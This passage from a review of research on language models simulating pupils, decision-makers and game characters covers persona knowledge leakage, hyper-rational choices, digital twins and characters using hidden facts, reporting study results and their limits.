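They ask researchers to label every simulator with one of five levels. At E0, the description doesn't specify what the pupil knows. A pupil at E1 has fixed gaps in knowledge, and one at E2 has gaps that change during a course. At E3, the pupil's errors come from explicit misconceptions, and at E4 the pupil's knowledge and the way it changes are fitted to data from real learners. The prompt for the Norwegian pupils belongs at E0 by these criteria, because it doesn't say what a ten-year-old can't do. Yuan and colleagues place MATHVC, a virtual classroom for middle-school mathematics, at E3. It stores what each character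 understands about the problem in a separate structure, and a controller rejects or regenerates any reply that refers to something missing from that structure.

### Raphael notices his mistake

Xu and colleagues studied teachers talking to simulated pupils whose descriptions were as detailed as Raphael's. Besides Raphael, the teachers talked to Cecilia, a first-grader who adds only by drawing circles and counting on, and Caleb, a fifth-grader who identifies a white powder by testing all five of its properties and doesn't realise that fewer tests could be enough. GPT-4o wrote Cecilia's answers, and GPT-5.3-chat wrote the others'.

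The material consisted of 130 conversations containing 3,339 utterances by simulated pupils. Human annotators marked 488 of these utterances as violations of the pupil's description. Xu and colleagues selected only conversations with at least one violation, so the counts show which kinds of violation are most common in such conversations, but not how common violations are in general.

The researchers sorted the violations with a short coding scheme:

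- **Knowledge leakage** is when the pupil uses knowledge or a method that the description rules out. A teacher asked how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325, and Raphael answered 295. By his own rule he should have said 315.
- **Metacognition leakage** is when the pupil recognises a misconception or learns something the description says they should not. Offered a hint, Raphael explained that he had gone wrong by always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger.
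- **Under-competence** is when the pupil fails at something the description says they can do. The remaining violations went into a category called "other".

Four language models classified each violation using the pupil's description and the conversation. At least three of them agreed in 78% of cases, and the researchers classified the rest by hand. A person checked 30 of the cases where the models had agreed, and made the same classification in 93% of them.

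Knowledge leakage made up 36.5% of Cecilia's violations, 66.9% of Raphael's and 55.4% of Caleb's. Metacognition leakage accounted for another 7.7%, 12.4% and 10.7%. Excess competence clearly predominated for Raphael and Caleb. Xu and colleagues conclude that it did in all three scenarios, but more than half of Cecilia's violations were of some other kind, since the two kinds of leakage come to at most 44.2%.

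Raphael's remark about his own mistake probably comes from the prompt. The designers had to describe the misconception there to give it to him, and his remark closely follows their wording. A real child with this misconception could not describe it so neatly, but the model is continuing a text that contains the diagnosis. In the same way, it may have a character mention a fact the character hasn't learned because the scene's description includes it.

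To find out what sets leakage off, Xu and colleagues went back to cases in which Raphael or Caleb had shown too much competence. They put the teacher's last question to five model configurations in four different ways:

- on its own, reworded where necessary so that it made sense;
- with the earlier conversation copied into the model's instructions;
- at the end of the original conversation, replayed turn by turn;
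- at the end of a new conversation, in which the tested model wrote all of the pupil's earlier answers itself.

With GPT-5.3-chat, Raphael violated his description again in 61.7% of trials when the question stood alone, and in 90.0%, 88.3% and 70.0% of trials in the other three set-ups, in the same order. Caleb's rate was 21.6% with the question alone and 47.1%, 37.3% and 33.3% in the other set-ups. Asking the question alone produced the fewest violations in four of the five configurations.

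Xu and colleagues suggest that in a long conversation, the instruction to keep a misconception competes with the model's tendency to answer the teacher helpfully. The choice of cases may also contribute, because the researchers chose points in conversations where GPT-5.3-chat had already failed, and replaying a conversation to the same model recreates the circumstances of the failure. This selection explains less well why most of the other models showed a similar pattern. The study was exploratory, and the researchers make no causal claim.

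More capable models generally violated the descriptions less often. This appears to contradict the reading test, where the strongest models matched the children least closely. The prompts may explain the difference. Raphael's prompt specifies the mistakes he makes, and a more capable model is probably better at following a detailed specification. The Norwegian prompt doesn't specify which errors to make, and a more capable model given that prompt answers more questions correctly. No experiment has varied the detail of the description and the strength of the model together.

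Letting a model reason at length before answering didn't reliably help. With GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort led to slightly fewer violations when the question stood alone, but more in the three set-ups with a conversation.

### Training a simulator on one pupil's answers

Writing out a description like Raphael's takes work, and most pupils' misconceptions are less tidy. In StudentSim, a method developed mainly at Microsoft Research, a model learns a pupil's errors from that pupil's records. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied StudentSim to chess players, people learning to write in English, and pupils doing mathematics.

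A single pupil rarely leaves enough records to train a model, so the training has two stages. In the first, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, is trained on the pooled records of 100 or 200 people in one subject, and learns the mistakes they share and how answers change after a tutor's comment. In the second, a separate copy is trained further on one person's records, about 1,000 for a chess player but only 73 for a learner of English. This produces 60 simulators, one per person.

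Yang and colleagues score each simulator on two measures. Behavioural fidelity is how well the simulator reproduces the person's answers to problems left out of its training. In chess, this is the share of positions in which it chooses the move the player chose. In mathematics, it is the share of questions on which the simulator picks the pupil's answer, right or wrong, from four options. In writing, it is how closely the rate and types of error in the simulator's essays match those in the learner's. Guidance responsiveness is how often the simulator produces the correct answer when given a wrong answer from the person and a tutor's comment.

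The table gives fidelity first and responsiveness second. The comparison model for chess is Maia2, which predicts human moves from a player's rating and can't take comments as input. For the other subjects it is Qwen3-4B without the training.

| Subject | Comparison model | GPT-5.4 with a description of the person | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.45 / 0.27 | 0.23 / 0.72 | 0.52 / 0.91 |
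| English writing | 0.51 / 0.02 | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.49 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.71 | 0.64 / 0.92 |

StudentSim's fidelity was the highest in every subject. In one chess position from Yang and colleagues, three players chose three different moves. Each player's own simulator reproduced that player's move, whereas Maia2 predicted the same move for everyone and GPT-5.4 was wrong each time. But in mathematics, StudentSim beat GPT-5.4 by less than three percentage points. The mathematics score also combines right and wrong answers, so a simulator could score well by agreeing with pupils mainly where they were right.

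The larger problem is with responsiveness, which is scored by comparing the simulator's revised answer with the correct one, not with what the real person did after reading the comment. The correct answer is the move a chess engine rates best in chess and the teacher's correction in writing. Language models wrote the tutor's comments for chess and mathematics, because the original records contained none. So StudentSim learned its initial mistakes from real people, but no real person's reaction to a comment went into its training or its score. In Yuan and colleagues' terms, only the starting state, not the learning, is calibrated to human data.

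A simulated mathematics pupil who corrects 92% of their mistakes after one comment may be learning faster than any real class. Yang and colleagues defend this choice because records of real reactions are expensive to collect, and a program for training AI tutors needs a pupil who responds to good guidance. That is reasonable for their purpose, but in the conversations with Raphael, the designers wanted him to keep his misconception no matter how well the teacher explained, and Xu and colleagues would count the same readiness to learn as leakage.

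Yang and colleagues also used a chess simulator to train an AI tutor, rewarding comments that led the simulated player to a better move. Competitive players found no seriously misleading error in 90.5% of this tutor's comments, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the pupil. However, only the reward based on StudentSim also penalised comments that misdescribed the board, so the higher accuracy may be due more to the penalty than to a more realistic pupil.

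### Younger personas do worse

Simulated pupils do too well for their age, but the age they are assigned still affects their performance. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, had Vicuna-13B, an early open model, play a simple game as people of different ages. The prompt began with a phrase such as "If you were a 4-year-old". In each of ten turns, the model chose between two options whose rewards varied around different hidden averages, so a good player would try both and then settle on the better one.

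Average winnings rose with the persona's age up to 20 and then showed no significant change up to 60. Younger personas were also more inclined to try the option they knew less about, which matches findings on real children. Salewski and colleagues compared this pattern with published research and had no children play the same game, so the experiment tests whether behaviour changes with age in the right direction, but not whether a simulated four-year-old plays like a real one.

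In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) chose a task on which children's progress is well documented. In one version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a drawer. Children have to predict where Maxi will look. Three-year-olds often choose the drawer because they know the chocolate is there. By four and a half, most children realise that Maxi will look in the cupboard.

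Milička and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 simulate 1,296 children aged one to six, each in conversation with a parent. The simulated children answered correctly more often and used more complex language as their age increased. GPT-4 followed the real developmental curve more closely than GPT-3.5-turbo did. The researchers conclude that models can play down their abilities to fit a persona.

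GPT-4 was too accurate mainly when the prompt stated no age and instead opened with about 100 lines of recorded conversation with a real child. The model had to infer the child's age from the way the child talked, and this did not limit the simulated child's reasoning enough. Another type of prompt first asked the model to explain, as an expert, how children's understanding of other minds changes with age, which supplied the expected pattern of failures before the simulated child spoke.

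The Maxi's chocolate test is also a classic of developmental psychology, so the models were probably trained on many accounts of which children fail it and how. Nobody has published comparable accounts of which ten-year-olds misread a particular Norwegian text. That may be why simulated three-year-olds fail as expected while simulated ten-year-olds pass almost everything, though the two studies also used different models and tasks.

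Some evidence suggests that personas in newer models respond to graded descriptions, but it concerns traits, not ability. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, gave five recent models descriptions of students with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD-related behaviour. Over nine turns of free conversation, the simulated students' answers to a questionnaire about themselves stayed stable, but independent raters saw the behaviour fade in students with moderate and high levels. Fixed questions about specific school situations removed up to 97% of this drift. Asking a persona about itself may therefore be a poor check on how it will behave. On ability, the paper cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which models told to simulate students of a given proficiency still did well on the tasks.

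A simulation can rank age groups correctly but get every group's pass rate wrong. Suppose that 20% of real three-year-olds, 50% of four-year-olds and 80% of five-year-olds pass a test, and that the simulated figures are 85%, 90% and 95%. The two sets of figures correlate perfectly, but simulated three-year-olds pass more often than real five-year-olds, and the simulated pass rate rises by 10 percentage points between ages three and five instead of 60. A researcher could use such a simulation to predict which age group will do better, but not to decide whether a question is too hard for four-year-olds.

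Performance improved with age in both experiments, so the persona prompt does affect the simulated person's ability, and the model's full ability does not carry over into every persona. Both accounts of the persona are consistent with this. On the predictor account, the model has learned from text that younger children do worse, but the prompt gives it too little information to work out how much worse. On the underlying-agent account, a capable agent is holding back but misjudges by how much.

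The two accounts could predict different results when the prompt gives the pupil's level. In the Norwegian control experiment, the prompt stated that the pupil got about two in three questions right. This information removed about three quarters of Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite's excess, as expected under the predictor account. It removed almost none of Llama-3.3-70B's, so something other than a lack of information must have kept that model's scores high.

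## Simulated decision-makers who reason better than people

Simulated people are hyper-rational when they follow a standard of rational choice more closely than real people do. Researchers use such standards because choices about money and risk often have no correct answer. For gambles, the usual standard is expected value, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of winning $12 has an expected value of $6, so someone who wants the most money on average should prefer it to a sure $5, but many people take the $5.

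Claims of hyper-rationality come from experiments that ask models to do different things. Some ask the model to solve the problem itself, others to predict what people would choose, and others to answer as a person. Taking the gamble is not a mistake if the model is choosing for itself, but it is wrong if the model is predicting or imitating someone who would have taken the $5.

### Solving the problem

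The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave questions of this kind to a series of OpenAI models. GPT-3 made errors that closely resembled people's intuitive ones. ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided them, and the researchers called their performance "hyperrational". This early study measured how well models solve problems, not how well they imitate people who get them wrong.

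Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, compared models with 50 people on a task with an exact solution. The player sees four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the other three 50%. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then has to name the button that favours red.

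Bayes' rule, which determines how evidence should change a probability, gives the best strategy. Before any press, each button has a probability of 1/4 of being the one that favours red. Suppose button A shows red. The special button would do this with probability 0.9 and an ordinary one with probability 0.5, so the probability that A is special rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.375.

A second red from A raises it to 0.52, whereas a green on the first press would have lowered it to 0.06. The best possible player always presses the most probable button available, names the most probable one at the end, and wins 67.8% of games, compared with 25% for guessing. The 50 people won about 61%, as did the best models, including GPT-5 mini.

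Guiomar and colleagues separated losses caused by pressing uninformative buttons from losses caused by drawing the wrong conclusion from the colours. When models could reason at length, their losses from wrong conclusions fell by 10.9 percentage points on average, but their losses from poor presses fell by only 3.0. Several reasoning models drew conclusions as well as people or better. Every model chose its presses worse than people did, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one condition. So even models solving the problem for themselves, without a persona, reasoned better than people in only part of the task.

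### Predicting what people will choose

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models predict what a participant would choose in 9,831 problems, each a choice between gambles. The models either answered directly or wrote out their reasoning first. The problems came from a large collection that records the share of answers each option received, with at least 15 people answering each problem.

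The table shows how strongly each model's predictions correlate with people's actual choices and with a rule that always picks the option with the higher expected value.

| Model | People's choices, direct | People's choices, with reasoning | Expected-value rule, direct | Expected-value rule, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
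| Claude 3 Opus | not run | 0.58 | not run | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the expected-value rule. When the models wrote out their reasoning, every model's predictions followed the rule more closely than people's choices did, and the correlation reached 0.94 for GPT-4o. Without written reasoning, the predictions were noisy and matched neither people's choices nor the rule well. According to the researchers' analysis, GPT-4 Turbo's direct answers sometimes ignored the probabilities.

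GPT-4o's predictions still correlated more strongly with people's choices than the expected-value rule did (0.61 compared with 0.48), so where the model departed from expected value, it tended to depart in the same direction as people.

Written reasoning also made the predictions too certain. When Llama-3-70B reasoned first, the correlation between its predictions and people's choices rose from 0.53 to 0.62, but its mean squared error rose from 0.114 to 0.163. A model that reasons first gives the same answer nearly every time, so its predicted share for an option is close to 0% or 100%. If 65% of people choose a gamble, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.12, compared with 0.02 for a prediction of 50%.

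Asking a model to predict one participant's choice may cause some of this, as the word "typical" may have done with the Norwegian pupils. The best guess about any single participant is whatever most people chose, so a model that always guesses this way predicts that 100% of people will choose that option. But when Liu and colleagues asked the models directly for the proportion of people who would choose each option, the results were similar, with slightly lower correlations with the rule. They were also similar when the prompt asked what "you" would choose; in that case, GPT-4o's choices had a correlation of 0.90 with expected value. Adding demographic profiles made little difference.

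Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to make the same predictions for monkeys. The choices it predicted were less rational than those it predicted for people, and closer to people's actual choices. GPT-4o could evidently predict less rational choices, but it did not do so when asked about human participants.

A second experiment asked models to infer people's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's, because people also interpret each other's choices as if they were rational. A model could therefore accurately represent how people think others behave and still predict badly how people actually behave. Liu and colleagues suggest that models assume rationality partly because editors remove mistakes and faulty logic from the text that models learn from.

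Recent models also follow expected value closely when they choose between a gamble and a sure option. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took 99.2% of gambles that were worth more on average than the sure option and 2.6% of those worth less. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, took 82.9% and 53.6%. When the two options were worth the same, GPT-5.2 took the gamble only 27.8% of the time, so it showed some of the usual human preference for a sure thing.

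A reasoning model can apparently have much the same biases as a person but apply them more consistently, so its choices can be consistent without being rational. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a formula with four adjustable parameters predicted the risky choices of three reasoning models almost perfectly, but the parameters for attitude to risk and probability weighting were similar in people and in most of the models. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that every model it tested distorted probabilities more than people did, although two of them almost always chose the option with the highest expected value based on those distorted probabilities. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo weighed the probabilities of gains more rationally than people did, and the probabilities of losses less rationally.

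### Forecasts that react too little

Operations management studies how firms order stock, forecast demand and organise queues, and its researchers have run laboratory experiments on the mistakes managers make. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated nine of these experiments with 11 models. The models often reproduced the direction of the published effects. In the experiments with a single decision-maker, Zhang and colleagues describe the models as more rational than people on average, because the models' decisions were closer to the optimum.

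The study aims to simulate human behaviour, but its prompts give the model a role, usually that of a manager, and tell it to maximise profit. They don't ask it to act like a typical participant, so a model that found the best possible order would be following the prompt.

One of the experiments tests the description "more rational" well, because the rational response changes with the setting. Participants forecast the next day's demand from past figures. Researchers summarise their behaviour with a smoothing factor, α, which measures how far a forecast moves towards the latest result:

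new forecast = old forecast + α × (actual demand − old forecast).

A forecaster with α = 0 ignores the latest error, while one with α = 1 sets the new forecast equal to the latest demand. The rational α is 0 in a stable setting, where day-to-day changes are passing noise, and 0.94 in an unstable setting, where most changes last. The last column below is the average distance from these two values.

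| Forecaster | α, stable setting | α, unstable setting | Average distance from rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0 | 0.94 | 0 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 | 0.164 | 0.331 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.152 | 0.261 | 0.42 |
| Llama-70B | 0.358 | 0.709 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.403 | 0.515 | 0.41 |

GPT-4's forecasts were much closer to the optimum than people's in the stable setting, but much farther from it in the unstable setting. For example, if the old forecast was 500 and actual demand was 600, the rational forecast in the stable setting stays at 500, while people move to 559 and GPT-4 to 516. In the unstable setting, the rational forecast is 594, and people move to 589 but GPT-4 only to 533.

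If GPT-4 were more rational than people, it should have done better in both settings. A simpler explanation is that it reacts weakly to new figures in any setting, which is right when the figures are noise. All four models reacted less than people in both settings. A rational forecaster would also tell the settings apart, raising α by 0.94 between them. People raised it by 0.30, GPT-4 by 0.17, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-72B by 0.11. Llama-70B raised it by 0.35, making it the only model that distinguished the settings better than people did, though only slightly.

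Similarly, better reasoning can make a simulation more human when the model starts out worse than people, as in an experiment on ordering stock. The player sells widgets for 25 days. Each widget costs $1 to order and sells for $2, daily demand is the total of three dice, and unsold widgets are worthless. An extra widget is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is at least one half. Three dice total 11 or more exactly half the time, so the best order is 10 or 11. Llama-70B ordered 9.2 on average, and 10.0 when the prompt told it to explain its reasoning first. The written reasoning brought its orders closer to both the optimum and people's orders.

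People outdo the models most clearly when they have to learn from what others do. In an experiment on queues, some customers know whether a product is good and others have to judge from the waiting time. A short wait can be a bad sign, like an empty restaurant, and a long one can be a good sign. No model responded to both signs. GPT-4 treated a short wait as a bad sign. When informed customers might be present, the share of its uninformed customers who bought after a one-week wait fell from 100% to 11.7%. But it didn't treat a longer wait as a good sign. Some small models failed even as informed customers, who only have to compare two payoffs. Llama-3B chose correctly 39% of the time.

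Most of the remaining mismatch was in the spread of the answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between simulated and real answers with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the answers would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. For Llama-70B, differences in spread accounted for over 70% of that distance in four of the nine experiments. Having the model write out its reasoning mostly shifted the average answer and did little to correct the spread. It also sometimes led the model to justify repeating one decision round after round, whereas people keep adjusting, often unwisely.

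### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulated participant whose prompt contains detailed information about one real person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, covering 164 outcomes and 1,784 people. The main results come from GPT-4.1.

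The twins' answers did not closely match those of the people they were modeled on. A score of 1 would mean that twin and person always gave identical answers, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins scored 0.748. Personas with only demographic details scored 0.746, and a prompt with no personal information scored 0.734. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was about 0.20. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

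Peng and colleagues list hyper-rationality as one of five distortions in digital twins. On questions with objectively correct answers, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge. Their answers also reflected better quantitative intuition than people's. They did not show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior third option makes the option it resembles more popular, or the compromise effect, in which an option gains from being in the middle.

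The twins' knowledge is the strongest of this evidence because their prompts, unlike Ms. Huang's, contained a good deal about what the person could and couldn't do. The prompts included the person's answers to 500 questions, of which 85 were on cognitive abilities and 48 came from experiments on common biases. Even with this record of their originals' mistakes, the twins answered new questions as if they made no mistakes. The record may have been hard to use, though, since it ran to about 128,000 characters and a model has to work out from old wrong answers what the person would get wrong next.

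The missing attraction and compromise effects are weaker evidence of better reasoning. A twin that picks the same option whatever else is on offer will show neither effect, and this takes no reasoning ability. The twins' low variation makes this explanation plausible.

The twins' rationality also depended on how famous the experiment was. People tend to stay with a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed no default effect in a newly designed experiment but a strong one in a classic version that is widely discussed in print. Peng and colleagues think the published findings influenced the answers. The twins' biases in the classic experiment may therefore reflect the literature more than the person being simulated, and a researcher who tested them only on famous experiments would have concluded that they were irrational in the way people are.

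Peng and colleagues specified the outcomes and the basic comparisons in advance, but their search for distortions was exploratory. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) responds to their list of five distortions in a later version, which reports that adding information from interviews and surveys reduced most of them. Hyper-rationality decreased only in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.

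### Effects that vanish, reverse or grow

*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated participants reproduce 45 findings from 12 published studies of people, all supported by later research. It used ten models and four kinds of prompt, ranging from no description to a full life story.

Where the original study had found an effect, 50% of the simulated comparisons showed no effect or the opposite one. This percentage covers all the comparisons across models and prompts, so it doesn't mean that half of the 45 findings always failed. Among the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the published size, excluding cases where the human effect was too close to zero to compare.

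One of the failures looks like excess rationality. In the classic framing experiment, people choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 lives. Most prefer to save 200 for certain when the options describe lives saved, but prefer the gamble when the same options describe deaths. Simulated participants often chose the certain option under both wordings. That consistency is rational, since the wordings describe identical outcomes, but a model that generally prefers safe options would make the same choices.

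Excess rationality doesn't explain the simulated effect sizes. Overestimates were more common than underestimates, and a more rational participant should show a smaller bias. Some of the findings also aren't biases. For example, students tend to believe that their peers are more comfortable with campus drinking than they are. That difference was 1.71 points in the original study but a median of only 0.63 in the simulations, and better reasoning about gambles wouldn't change it.

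The descriptions helped little. Telling a model to act as a human participant improved agreement with people on 15 of the 45 findings and worsened it on another 15. Demographic details raised the average agreement score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a life story added nothing on average.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, give further reason to doubt that models are too rational in general. They had 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt described the purchase as a treat rather than a routine replacement. Paying with a gift card instead of a bank account raised premium choices by 36%, although the buyer could keep any unspent money either way. Neither larger models nor written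 reasoning reliably reduced this sensitivity to context.

Sun and colleagues compared the models with an economic theory of human choice and earlier findings, not with new participants. According to the theory, thinking of a purchase as a treat makes people care less about price and more about quality. The models changed in both of these ways in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. So the cues swayed the models as they sway people, but apparently not for the same reasons.

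### What counts as rational

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, offers a general explanation of why simulated players reason too well. Economists often describe a human decision as the answer that a perfect reasoner would give plus a correction, δ:

human decision = rational decision + δ.

Teo interprets δ as a sign of bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people have limited time and mental capacity and so rely on shortcuts. A model playing a famous game doesn't have these limits. It can recall the solution from textbooks, so it makes the rational decision, with no δ. Teo predicts that in an unfamiliar game, a model will make different errors from those people make.

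The prediction fits some of the evidence that Teo collects from 15 studies. In a "beauty contest", players choose numbers, and the winner is whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, such as two thirds. If every player reasons perfectly, they all choose zero. People usually choose much higher numbers, while models choose numbers closer to zero. In the ultimatum game, where a rational responder accepts any offer above zero, models with more reasoning ability came closer to the theoretical solution than to the results from human players.

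Other evidence in the same collection contradicts Teo's account, under which GPT-3.5 should play close to the rational solution. The rational choice in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is to betray, but GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. It also gave away more than people do in the dictator game, in which the rational player keeps everything. Training that makes a model considerate may explain these results better, though Teo's collection can't establish this. Teo proposes four tests of the account, such as whether a model plays the same way when the game is reworded, but doesn't carry them out.

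Whether the cooperative answers count as rational also depends on the definition of rationality. *Rationality Check!* (2025), a benchmark of rationality in models, counts their strong inclination to cooperate as high "collective rationality", though the same behaviour is irrational by the standard of a single self-interested player. A claim that simulated people are too rational therefore means little without a stated standard of rationality.

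Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran a large set of experiments, originally designed to reveal human biases, on several families of models. More advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, such as how much risk to accept. On tasks about beliefs, such as judging how likely something is, advanced large models often gave the rational answer. This difference fits much of the evidence above. Unlike most preference tasks, belief tasks usually have an answer that a model can calculate or recall.

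Simulated people know too much or reason too well when the task has a calculable answer, the prompt asks for a person's response, and they come closer to that answer than real people do. The gamble predictions with written reasoning and the twins' perfect knowledge both meet these conditions. The forecasts don't, because GPT-4 was closer to the optimum in only one of the two settings, and the prompt had asked for profit rather than a person's response. Uniform answers, extra generosity and exaggerated effects are other kinds of mismatch and need other remedies. For example, prompting a simulated forecaster to reason less could make it react even more weakly.

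Researchers can test whether simulated participants reason too well by using two versions of a problem that look much the same but have different rational answers, as with the stable and unstable forecasts. A habit such as caution or weak reaction can match the rational answer in one version but will miss it in the other. The problems should also be new, because the twins' behaviour in the default experiments depended on whether the experiment was already famous.

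## Characters who use facts hidden from them

Comparing two nearly identical versions of a problem can also catch a character using a fact they could not know. For example, suppose a game character doesn't understand Spanish. Two mechanics nearby say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the character answers that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse.

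This exchange comes from an experiment in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026). Gemma-4-31B, an open model, wrote the character's reply. Games and simulations of this kind record who is present in each scene, who can hear whom, and which languages each character speaks. The program passes this record to a language model, which writes one character's lines at a time. The model's input therefore contains more than the character perceives, including the Spanish sentence, which the model can translate. Raphael's prompt likewise contained a diagnosis he shouldn't have known, but Zhang's prompts also state the limits of what the character can perceive.

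### The curse of knowledge in people

People have a milder form of this trouble, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Once people know something, they find it hard to judge what someone without that information would think or do. In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, Birch and Bloom (2007) told adults about a girl called Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges the containers, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. The participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. Those who didn't know where the violin was gave the red container 23% on average, while those who knew it was in the red container gave it 34%. The bias appeared only when the violin's real location was also a plausible place for her to look.

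Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran the experiment seven more times with 3,074 people in total. They found a bias in the same direction but less than half as large (0.20 standard deviations instead of 0.47), and they doubt that it matters much in everyday life. Samuel (2022), in *A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty?*, notes that several other teams have found the effect with similar stories, so there is more doubt about how large it is than about whether it exists.

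### Twin scenes and net use

A character who names the right hiding place may simply have guessed it, so Zhang wrote every scene in two versions that differ only in the hidden fact. In one pair, Alex says either that the glove is in the church or that the broom is in the stairwell, and the record marks the remark as inaudible to a character named Mira Sen. Mira's companion then asks what information she got about the item and its location. With Qwen3.5-9B writing her lines, Mira reports hearing Alex mention the glove in the church in one version and the broom in the stairwell in the other.

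Zhang's measure, net use, compares how often replies name each of the two facts:

net use = share of replies naming the scene's own fact − share of replies naming the twin's fact.

A reply counts if it names either the object or the place. Each of Mira's two replies names the fact from its own scene and not the one from the twin scene, so net use for the pair is 100 percentage points. If a model ignored Alex's remark and always had Mira guess the church, it would score +1 in the glove version and −1 in the broom version, which average to zero. Net use therefore measures how far the hidden fact changes the replies, but it doesn't show which individual replies relied on it.

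A character who always claimed to have heard nothing would also have a net use of zero, but would be useless in a game. Zhang therefore ran versions of the scenes in which the character can hear and understand the speech, and recorded the share of replies that used the fact, called permitted use. In separate calls, Zhang asked the model to translate the foreign sentence and, out of character, to say whether the character could hear or understand what was said. A program scored the replies by looking for 12 objects and 12 places. Human annotators agreed with it on 773 of 782 sampled replies.

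### Stating a boundary and keeping it

The first study used 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with at most 40 billion parameters each. The models played three characters from a role-playing game. In some scenes the speech was in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, and the record's list of languages the character knew did not include the one spoken. Net use averaged 66.7 points in these scenes. In other scenes the speech was in English but the record marked it as inaudible to the character, and net use averaged 72.2 points. Every model scored above 45 points in both conditions. Gemma-4-31B's character described one inaudible conversation as "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer".

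These answers came from the hidden speech itself. When Zhang replaced it with meaningless noise in the same form, only 0.3% of replies named the fact. The fact leaked even when the companion didn't ask for it. For speech in an unknown language, net use was 81.7 points when the companion asked what had been said and 52.7 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it.

Misreading the record explains little of this. In the language scenes, ten of the 11 models correctly answered 87% to 100% of the time that the character could not understand the speech. The other, GLM-4.7-Flash, always answered that the character did understand. Two of the ten often misread the mark for inaudible speech, so part of their score in the scenes with inaudible speech reflects that mistake. When Zhang counted only scenes where the model had answered correctly, net use was 68.4 points, compared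 with 66.7 overall. Some replies plainly contradict themselves. In one, the character reports that the speakers are discussing an envelope, adds "I can't understand a word they're saying", and then mentions the parking lot.

Researchers had seen a similar gap in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want. In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found that models could often identify what a character in a short story knew but then failed to use this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) defines the gap as accuracy on questions about a mental state minus accuracy on questions that require using it. A model can have a gap near zero by doing well on both or badly on both, so the gap has to be read alongside the two accuracies. Net use has to be read alongside permitted use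 for much the same reason.

Stating the boundary more directly helped, but not enough. Net use was 21.6 points lower when the record marked the speech itself as not understood than when it listed the character's languages. A sentence saying that the character doesn't speak the language lowered it by 32.7 points. Even with that sentence, net use fell below 20 points for only three models and stayed between 39 and 69 for six.

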